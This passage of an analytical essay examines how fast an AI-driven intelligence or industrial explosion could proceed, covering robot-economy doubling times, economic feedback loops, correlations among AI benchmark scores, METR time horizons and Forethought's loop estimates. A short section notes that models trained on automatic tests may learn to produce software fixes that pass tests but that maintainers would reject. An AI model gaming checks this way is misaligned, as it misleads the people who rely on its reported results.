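Consumption slows growth more than all the factors above combined. Davidson made a similar point in a reply to readers of *The Industrial Explosion*. The paper's estimates assume that all output goes into expansion, but robots would double only a fifth as fast if people kept consuming 80% of output. Binder expects people to consume less than that, because countries and companies that invest more in growth would soon overtake the rest.

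These doubling times are much shorter than the decades the economy now takes to double, but they are less dramatic when compared with the growth of AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months. Binder's robot economy matches that only if its factories never stop and it has no delays or consumers. AI computing power can grow this fast because chips keep getting better and because they still take up a small share of the economy, which can rise. Once that share stops rising, the number of chips can grow only as fast as the economy that makes them. At first, then, the chip-production loop would mostly keep the growth in computing power from slowing down, and would speed it up only if the robots also improved the technology.

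An economy built for the fastest possible growth also wouldn't concentrate on AI. In Binder's calculation, data centers make up only 0.5% of its output, while machinery makes up 17%, about 16 times machinery's current share. A planner who wanted better AI would shift some output from machinery to chips and accept slower growth. Robots need chips too, so if chip factories turned out to be unusually hard to automate, the shortage would hold back both AI and robots.

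### Energy, mines and the problem of getting started

Readers who criticized *The Industrial Explosion* mostly focused on physical limits. One pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. A solar-powered factory therefore couldn't copy itself in less than a year, and would need longer if it also had to make batteries for the night. Another reader replied that this is a limit of current panels, not a law of physics, since duckweed runs on sunlight and can double in days. Both are right, and the limit matters most for the first few doublings, before AI has had time to improve the panels. Binder reaches a similar figure by a different method. He finds that an economy on wartime schedules would double every 18 months on solar power and batteries, or every 17 months on nuclear power, even with no delays and no output going to consumption.

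Oil is the resource most likely to run short, so an alternative might be needed. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil. Other minerals worry him less. He expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to take two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would hardly slow growth.

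The cost of mining may matter less than the time it takes. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar cited industry averages of more than a decade to explore a site and show that a mine is feasible, 1.8 years for planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years for construction and setup. Davidson replied that construction time alone doesn't determine how fast mining can grow. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, the robots can start building eight times their current mining capacity now, and it will be ready when there are eight times as many robots.

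This answer works well for construction, although whatever goes into an unfinished mine produces nothing until the mine opens. Binder estimates that the whole economy would double every 18 months instead of every 11 if each piece of a new building or mine waited two years on average before it became useful, and other equipment waited six months. The answer works less well for exploration and permits. Robots might survey sites faster than people do, but the authorities decide how long a permit takes, and Davidson and Hadshar explicitly leave out such human obstacles.

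Davidson argues that raw materials can't have held growth back much, because society has spent only a small part of its income on them for centuries. A reader countered that the economy has grown by only four or five orders of magnitude in the last 10,000 years. On that record, a serious shortage would be surprising during the next tenfold expansion, but not during the next thousandfold one.

The expansion also has to start from today's economy, which makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder modeled this transition and found that total production would take several years to double even if AI could do all human work from the first day. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise and factories might even hire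 more people.

Some jobs may take longer to automate. Binder argues that this would delay the explosion but not prevent it, because people freed from other jobs could do whatever robots couldn't. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. The arithmetic is the same as for partly automated research, but here the limit is high enough to leave time for automating the remaining tasks. This assumes that people can easily move into those tasks, but an accountant, for example, can't fill in for an engineer who maintains chip-printing machines.

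Governments could also forbid the expansion, but Binder thinks a permanent ban would be hard to maintain because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. A blogger who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to establish how likely it is. This criticism seems fair, because input-output tables can show that steel, copper and construction time allow a doubling every year or two, but not whether AI will be able to run a steel mill or whether voters will allow it.

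### Paid work that buys chips

The economic loop can start without any robots. Suppose an AI handles customer complaints for an insurance company more cheaply than its staff. The insurer pays the AI's developer, which spends part of the money on chips to train a better model. That model can then take on more of the insurer's work.

In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, each of which is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. For example, if AI that is 1% better brings in 2% more revenue, 1% more revenue buys 0.5% more computing power, and 1% more computing power makes AI 0.4% better, the loop has a strength of 0.4 (2 × 0.5 × 0.4). Sustained acceleration requires a total strength above 1, so this loop could not sustain it alone. But the strengths of different loops add up, so a weak economic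 loop could still bring the total above 1 if the software loop fell slightly short.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary work will matter more than research. They predict that AI will spread through the economy job by job, and that its progress will come mostly from larger computing infrastructure and less from research. They call the eventual result a "general automation explosion".

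They first argue that formal research contributes little to growth. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and about as much to public research, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. US employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They conclude that a company trying to make money with AI should aim at ordinary jobs, especially since most of the benefits of research go to other companies.

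Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that these figures might undercount research. But they calculate that even if research were responsible for all growth in the combined productivity of labor and capital, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labor.

They also doubt that automated AI research could accelerate for long without more chips. They argue that researchers and experiments are probably complements, like labor and equipment in American manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.7. At that value, the formula used earlier for a company with a fixed supply of experiments would limit the speed-up to about five times, however many AI researchers the company had. Going further would require more chips, so AI would have to work throughout the industries that supply them.

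The last part of the argument is that research requires skills other than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, it was enough for just one. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had a language model classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and the pattern was much the same. They conclude that any AI able to do all the tasks of a researcher could already do a large share of ordinary jobs, so automation would reach offices and shops before laboratories.

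But the software loop doesn't need medical scientists. AI research involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals, and AI companies already have the data to train models to do it, so an AI could become good at AI research while it was still bad at most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett could answer that AI research also requires long projects, cooperation and judgment, and research agents are indeed still weakest at judgment. However, this shows only that AI research is hard to automate completely, not that shops and offices will be automated first.

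Their growth figures also don't show where an intelligence explosion would begin. AI research employs so few people that automating it would hardly raise national income directly. Its importance depends on what the improved AI can do afterward. In the LessWrong discussion of their essay, one of the two wrote that he expects AI to match or surpass people at practically everything in the long run, but that this doesn't make research the main source of its value. He may well be right about that, but an intelligence explosion could still begin with AI research.

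Evidence since 2025 favors the reply on which kind of automation comes first. METR's finding that AI has caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is hard to reconcile with the prediction that research automation would come late and matter little. Erdil and Barnett's argument that decades of better programming tools had never caused an explosion in research also looks weaker now. Their point about chips has held up better, because Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing throughout METR's study. If a shortage of chips stops the software loop, only more or better chips can restart it, and broad automation would then matter as much as they say.

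Their route would probably be slow to start. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He thought most people expect it to take longer, but many AI developers expect it far sooner.

### What robots can do now

Robot arms have been strong and precise for more than half a century, but their weakness has been control, because engineers had to program each movement of an industrial arm in advance. Binder reported in August 2026 that robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also give higher-level instructions to robot arms, drones and robot dogs.

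Such demonstrations show that a robot can do a task, but usually not how often it fails or how long it can go without help. Factory deployments are a better test. Figure, an American robot maker, reported that its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months in 2025, in about 1,250 hours. The work was useful, but it was a single repetitive task, and the figures come from the company that sells the robots. Even if one robot did all the work, it ran for less than a sixth of those eleven months, whereas Binder's six-week payback assumes a robot that works around the clock.

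Price is a smaller obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Cars contain similar parts, so Binder thinks mass production could bring the price of a capable robot down to tens of thousands of dollars.

He also thinks physical skills will follow once AI can do every remote job, because such an AI would already need to reason about space, predict how objects behave and keep learning. On this view, physical skill would result from very general AI and is unlikely to be a first step toward it. Forethought likewise expects chip production to be automated last, partly because robotics has advanced relatively slowly. No robots today come close to building a chip factory on their own, and most of the machines needed to do it don't exist yet.

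### What AI can do in ordinary paid work

AI is much further along in office work, but its measured performance depends on how much of a job the test covers. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. However, each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model didn't have to find out what a client wanted or respond to criticism.

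The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a month later, uses whole projects. It includes 240 jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch passed on only 2.5% of the projects, even though the test leaves out jobs that require teamwork or talking with the client.

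These results are too old to show what current models can do, but they came out within weeks of each other, so the difference between nearly half and 2.5% shows how much the choice of test matters. An AI can produce a good document when someone has defined the task and still fail to deliver a finished project. For the economic loop, the 2.5% result matters more if clients want to replace a freelancer, and the higher result matters more if they want to make an employee faster.

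In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher makes the same distinction about his own job. He describes tasks from his work, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model, and forecasts when AI will do them well enough for him to use the result. One forecast is a 50% chance by mid-2028, but he adds that this doesn't mean he expects to lose his job by early 2029. Binder has tried to automate his own job with current systems and says he failed.

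Running a business is a broader test, because the agent has to decide what to do as well as how to do it. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It sold some goods below cost, gave too many discounts and lost money. Later versions did better, but in August 2026 Binder still compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Running the shop was also easier than running a real business in some ways, because people did the physical work and nobody's livelihood depended on the profits.

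AI can bring in money without running a business by itself, however, and a weak economic loop already operates with people at every step. Customers pay for chatbots and coding tools, and AI companies spend the proceeds on computing power. By outside estimates, OpenAI took in a little under $4 billion in 2024 and spent about $7 billion on computing power. Revenue could have paid for at most about half of that computing, and investors had to cover the rest. Both figures have grown a great deal since then.

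Investors make the loop faster than revenue alone would allow, because they pay for chips based on work that AI may do later. They can also withdraw the money if that work doesn't appear. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the whole economy may limit future growth in computing power. Investors can't remove the last limit. Once chips take up as large a share of the economy as people are willing to give them, spending on chips can keep growing only if the economy does, and AI would have to be good enough at ordinary work to produce that growth.

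## Whether the three abilities come apart

There are two rival claims about whether an AI good enough at ordinary work to keep the economy growing would also be an excellent AI researcher and chip designer.

One view is that algorithm design, hardware design and real-world task skill all depend on a single general ability. If so, an AI able to take over one kind of work would be close to taking over the others, and all three abilities would arrive within a year or so of each other. The opposing view is that each ability depends on its own training data and feedback. An AI could then get much better at one while the others hardly changed, and the gaps could last for years.

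Even good evidence that the three abilities have a common cause wouldn't show whether they would arrive together, because some work may require far more general ability than other work. Suppose AI gains 15 points a year on an index of general ability, and needs 170 points to do algorithm research, 180 to design chips and 215 to run a chip factory. It would then be able to run the factory three years after it could do the research, even though both depend on the same general ability.

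### Arguments for one ability and for many

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the ability to steer events toward preferred outcomes, as a chess program steers a game toward a win. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes people from natural selection, which designs many kinds of things but takes far longer. Yudkowsky says better thinking could produce, for example, a more persuasive argument, a faster processor or a DNA sequence for an unusual protein, so he treats chip design as one use of the same ability.

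A definition can't show that this ability is a single thing an engineer could improve. Yudkowsky warns that he devised his definition for other purposes and that it may not suit the study of an intelligence explosion.

Hanson, who debated the matter with Yudkowsky online in 2008, argued that minds, like economies, improve through many separate innovations, most of them small. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he compared "intelligence" to "betterness". Roads and medicines can both get better, but nobody expects to discover a theory of betterness that improves both. If intelligence is a summary word of the same kind, a company that wants an AI to design chips has to work on that skill specifically.

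The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence makes sense only in relation to an environment and the problems it poses. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. People also get much of their ability from tools, books and other people, so he expected a better brain to achieve little on its own. Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved on the savannah and had hardly changed by the time people went to the Moon, so an ability that evolved in one environment can work in a very different one.

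Yudkowsky's reply seems right, but people had to spend years learning engineering before they could go to the Moon. A general ability to learn is different from skill in a particular field, and Naam points out that even the best AI models need far more training data than people do. Chollet drew a similar distinction in 2019. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can give a model with enough training data even if it can't reason in general.

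Another reason to expect gaps comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that evolution has highly refined perception and movement, which animals have depended on for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This suggests that AI will master algorithm design before physical work. But it is not a reason to expect a long gap between algorithm design and circuit design, since both are abstract.

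### What AI models' test scores have in common

Psychologists have long asked the same question about human abilities. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers look for such a common factor with factor analysis or a similar method, principal component analysis.

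They start with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns to the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If *n* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation ρ with each other, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

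share = (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60% of the variance in standardized scores. The share rises to 92% if the correlation is 0.9. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, each component accounts for 20%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and its main weights are all positive and of similar size. A model that does well on science questions therefore tends to do well on programming and mathematics too. The second component is much smaller and barely exceeds what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out tasks step by step, but comparatively weak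 at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

Epoch describes two worlds that would both produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve many abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies also spend heavily on specialized training data for particular industries, which would be odd if general training were enough.

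The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a common factor doesn't require a common ability. Suppose there are 100 independent small skills and each benchmark draws on a random 70 of them. Two benchmarks then share about 49 skills, which gives them a correlation of about 0.7. The first component of five such benchmarks would account for 76% of the variation, although no general ability exists. Hanson's view of intelligence is close to Thomson's model, so even a very large first component can't refute it.

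### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between scores on different AI benchmarks, and the correlation is similar whether or not both benchmarks are from the same category, such as coding or mathematics. Scores could be correlated because newer models usually have more computing power and better data behind them, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations. GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a 2025 model on almost any test, so including both models raises the correlation between almost any two tests.

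Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. From each model's score, he subtracted the score expected of a model released on the same date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Release date therefore explains part of the common factor, but probably not most of it.

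Correcting for release date doesn't show that skill transfers from one field to another, however, because it leaves other shared causes in place. Two models released in the same month can differ tenfold in training compute, and the one trained with more will usually be better at both mathematics and programming, even if practice in one doesn't improve the other. Developers with more money can also afford better data in every field.

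Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialized. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But these groups contain only eight, seven and four models, so the trend could easily be due to chance, as he acknowledges. He also finds that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the common factor, and treats this as a sign of hidden specialization. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as his do, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he finds.

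A company could test transfer directly by training two copies of a model with the same compute, giving one of them extra practice in programming, and comparing both on circuit design and office work. Without such experiments, Claudiness is among the better clues, and it suggests only limited transfer from coding to mathematics. The correlations come from tests for language models, which don't include running a chip factory or controlling a robot, so a common factor among them may not extend to physical work.

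### Time horizons in different fields

Correlations show whether abilities rise together, but the timing depends on how far apart they are. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI has an even chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length is the time human experts need, so the horizon measures difficulty and not how long an AI can work on its own. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

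P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's main tests, β is about 0.6, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take a person about 24 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across fields using existing results. The individual figures are rough because METR often had only a total score for each model and sometimes had to estimate how long the tasks take people.

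| Field | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, computer use is nearly two years behind programming, which agrees with METR's own estimate of about two. A field equally far behind that improved only as fast as self-driving would need more than nine years to reach programming's current level, so differences in growth rates can matter more than the size of the gap at any one time.

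Some gaps may also have simple causes. OSWorld, which tests how well an AI operates a computer from images of the screen, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Fixing the clicking could make an AI look far more capable at office work without improving its reasoning. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the text of a web page, so clicking isn't the whole problem.

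None of these tests covers chip design. METR says they hardly measure the key skills of managers or nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Tests tend to be easier for AI than real work in the same field because a computer can score them easily. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A year and a half later, in September 2026, Naam wrote that AI was becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics, particularly at writing proofs and finding counterexamples to major conjectures. His example was OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. He added that such skill doesn't guarantee equally good judgment in other fields.

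*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

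These results are hard to reconcile with a general ability that improves everything at about the same pace. Judgment may still be improving, though, because a count of zero useful evaluations wouldn't show whether the newest models came closer than older ones. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, so the gap is partly within algorithm design.

### From a passing score to a useful result

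Even in programming, where AI is strong, test results can overstate how well it does real work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI agents fix problems in existing software, and automatic tests check the fixes. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which about half of the recent agents' fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

OpenAI's data on its own research show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that the company's models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also reports that their internal time horizon, the length of task they complete with 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts had predicted. He blames the need to score benchmarks mechanically, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy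 ones.

Part of the difference may come from how METR measures time. The people it times on its tasks are usually new to the problem, like a recently hired employee, and need longer than someone who knows the project. A three-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced OpenAI researcher much less time. This could shrink the gap between the two horizons, but it wouldn't explain why one grows more slowly.

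### Training on tasks with automatic checks

The most common explanation for these gaps is that AI companies can train models best on tasks a computer can check, because cheap, fast scoring lets a model learn from far more attempts. Naam calls a field "highly verifiable" if machines can generate unlimited training data and check answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Examples include chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming.

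Faster checks let a company get far more results per day. The table shows how many it would get if it always kept 1,000 attempts running. The times for chip layout and chip processes are based on the hardware figures given earlier, while the others are assumptions for illustration.

| Work | How to check an attempt | Time per attempt | Results per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a small program faster | Timer and comparison of outputs | 10 minutes | 144,000 |
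| Laying out part of a chip | Chip design software | 72 hours | 333 |
| Changing a chip-making process | Test wafers | 3 months | 11 |
| Choosing a research direction | Performance of later models | 6 months | 5 or 6 |
| Picking up a part with a robot | Camera | 1 minute | 1,440,000 |

The last row shows that some physical work can be checked quickly. A camera can show at once whether a robot has picked up a part. But the company would need 1,000 robots and a way to put the parts back and repair the machines. Simulated robots need none of this, though a movement that works in a simulation may fail in a real workshop. Driving is even harder to check because serious mistakes are rare. A company may need to test new software over a very long distance to find out whether it makes fewer of them.

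This mechanism implies that AI will progress unevenly within each ability as well as between them. In algorithm design, AI should master small, measurable improvements before it can choose a research program. In hardware, it should learn to write circuit code first, then design layouts, then develop manufacturing processes. In physical work, it should master short, repetitive movements well before it can build a factory. In paid work, it should be able to write well-defined documents early and manage a business late.

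The evidence fits this fairly well, with some exceptions. A computer can time code for running AI models and check its output, yet OpenAI's agents usually failed at tasks that involved such code. So fast checking may be necessary for rapid progress but not enough. An automatic test may also miss many of the ways a change can harm a large existing system.

The prediction would fail if skill at checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers this the central question. There is some evidence of such transfer, since Anthropic's models have also become better at research decisions, but METR's November results suggest that it is limited so far. Developers could also train one model to grade another's work on open-ended tasks, but the second model can learn only what the grader recognizes. If automatic tests pass software repairs that a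 maintainer would reject, a model trained on those tests may get better at writing such repairs.

### Whether AI research needs real-world skill

Real-world task skill includes open-ended work with unclear goals and slow feedback. Choosing what to research closely fits this description, even though it can be done entirely on a computer. The software loop may therefore depend on part of real-world task skill, which seems quite separate from algorithm design.

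The ability to design tests matters most if the loop is to run without people. An AI that improves AI has to know whether a new model is really better, and existing tests stop being useful once models score close to 100% on them. Someone then has to design new ones. If AI does this badly, each generation may score higher while improving little at anything people care about, much as AlphaChip's score often failed to predict the quality of the finished layout. METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were not useful is therefore more relevant to an intelligence explosion than poor performance at, say, grading philosophy.

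But this is only one kind of evaluation, and METR's staff may have higher standards than a training program needs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. A company can also keep people in charge of the tests while AI does most of the other research. Progress could then speed up a great deal but would still depend on human judgment.

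Anthropic's figures roughly fit this situation. According to Naam, they show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but none that it completed autonomously. If the last human contributions are mainly judgment, an AI that could replace them might also be good at managing projects and running a business. Erdil and Barnett's argument that a complete researcher could already do many ordinary jobs would then apply, at least to office work. AI could learn to do most algorithm research years before it learns to do open-ended paid work, but learn to do *all* algorithm research at about the same time as that work. Physical work could still come much later.

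But research judgment may be a narrower skill. An AI trained on records of thousands of experiments might learn which ideas work in larger models without learning how to handle an angry customer. Small experiments could give it more practice, at least on questions whose answers don't change with scale. According to Infobae, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If AI begins to choose successful research directions there while it still runs shops badly, that will be good evidence that the two skills are separate.

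## How the starting ability changes forecasts of speed and size

If AI becomes an excellent researcher years before it can run a factory, the software loop will at first operate alone on whatever chips exist. Forecasters then have to estimate how fast that loop would go, how far it would get before the improvements ran out, and how much the other loops would add once they started.

### Forethought's estimates for the three loops

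In 2025, Forethought published rough figures for each loop, assuming that AI does all the work in the loop and that neither regulation nor conflict slows it down.

| Loop | Time lag | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less to improve an existing one | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
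| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

The probabilities are judgments based on the estimates of *r* for software, the long record of improvement in chips, and the argument that robots can build more robots.

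Forethought also gives about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. The 75% is a little low, because if software and chip technology were independent, there would already be an 82.5% chance that at least one of them could sustain acceleration by itself. It makes sense if the two tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on how much AI can achieve by thinking without more experiments. Or the numbers, which Forethought calls very rough, may be too rough for this arithmetic.

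The room to grow is even less certain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 calculations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would give five orders of magnitude of improvement. The other seven are a guess about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, for which there is no example. If the first expert-level AI took only 10^27 calculations to train, matching human efficiency would give three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total would fall from twelve to ten. On the other hand, Forethought counts only training efficiency, which leaves out gains such as better ways of using a finished model.

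Forethought expects about two orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology from the present type of chip. It reaches six by assuming that chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase information. Energy also limits chip production, so the estimate for production is much higher if the sun's whole output is available.

Because the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add up to 12 for software alone, 18 with chip technology added, and 23 with chip production on Earth as well. If each thousandfold increase keeps bringing a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, software alone would bring four such leaps. Chip technology would add two more, and chip production would add between two and five.

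These leaps may not continue, though. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI good at work whose quality no algorithm can score. He also lists factors that could stop an explosion far below physical limits, including missing training data, the limits of neural networks, and weaknesses in the AI that started it. Explosions that begin with different abilities could therefore end at different levels.

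Forethought thinks growth in effective compute could conceivably reach a top speed of about one doubling a day eventually, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. It argues that developers could test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number within days. This evidence shows only that doubling in days isn't obviously impossible. Forethought concedes that a fruit fly's brain can't run any program one chooses, and that flexible chips may take longer to make.

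### Gradual, bumpy and rapid explosions

Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the *gradual* one, growth becomes self-sustaining only once chip production is automated. Growth starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, and each doubling eventually takes months or less.

In the *bumpy* scenario, a rapid software explosion adds about three orders of magnitude, comparable to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and then slows. The chip loops take over later and start somewhat slowly. In the *rapid* scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI then finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so the other loops start before software progress has noticeably slowed.

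Whether a software explosion is bumpy or rapid depends partly on how long *r* stays above 1. Burtsev models a research field in which progress gets harder as the field approaches a limit. His ratio plays the same role as *r* and, if the feedback stays equally strong, falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the limit. A field that starts with a ratio of 1.5 stops accelerating once it has covered a third of the distance. Using Forethought's figure of 12 orders of magnitude for the full distance, acceleration would stop after four, close to the three in the bumpy scenario. With a starting ratio of 3, it would stop after eight. Progress would then continue but keep slowing, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away.

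The rapid scenario would also require large gains from each training run. To gain six orders of magnitude in a year from four three-month runs, a company would have to make AI about 32 times as efficient with each run. Forethought estimates that efficiency has recently doubled every six months, which amounts to a gain of about 1.4 times per run. The company could get some of the gain by improving finished models, which takes much less time, but it would have to find a great many such improvements. The bumpy scenario therefore looks easier to reach than the rapid one, though either would require a software loop strong enough to accelerate.

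Forethought says people have given little strategic thought to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

### Partial automation in several fields

All these estimates assume that AI has taken over the whole of a loop. It will more likely do part of the work in several fields at once. Cunningham and colleagues leave a model with separate research sectors to future work, but Davidson and colleagues have built one. Growth in their model becomes explosive when

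fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − α) > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in the ordinary production of goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in general research, which covers all other technology. Each *r* is the return to research effort in its field, and 1 − α is labor's share of income.

The terms come from following a 1% increase in AI labor around the loops. The increase eventually improves software by fS × rS percent and chips by fH × rH percent. It also improves general technology by fA × rA percent, which raises output. Some of that output pays for new equipment, which raises output again, so the formula divides this term by labor's share. AI that does ordinary work adds another fY percent to output. Higher output pays for more chips. AI labor is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, so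 these percentages add together. If the total is more than 1%, the original increase has led to a larger one, and growth speeds up.

Davidson and colleagues use an *r* of 1 for software, 5 for hardware (from the history of chips) and 0.32 for general research, with a labor share of 0.6.

| What AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| 100% of software research | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and of hardware research | 1.02 |
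| 100% of software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

With these values, automating one task in five in hardware research does as much as automating all of software research. This result depends heavily on the hardware *r* of 5, which overstates what thinking alone would achieve, so it is weak evidence against the usual view that software matters most. With a hardware *r* of 2.5, AI would have to do 40% of hardware research to reach the threshold, or 29% of both hardware and software research. With an *r* of 0.5, automating hardware research alone could not reach the threshold, and AI would have to do two-thirds of both.

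The last row of the table describes a simulation in which Davidson and colleagues calibrated the model to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, growth reaches infinity within six years. Software contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which is enough for steady growth but not for an explosion. The 5% shares contribute the remaining 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware, so a small amount of automation in chip research turns steady growth into explosive growth. The six-year figure depends on the assumed automation and doesn't predict when companies will achieve it.

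The formula needs the fixed share of all tasks that AI does without people, but Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research counts work that Claude leads under supervision. If 26% were the right figure for the whole industry, AI would need to do only about 15% of hardware research to cross the threshold.

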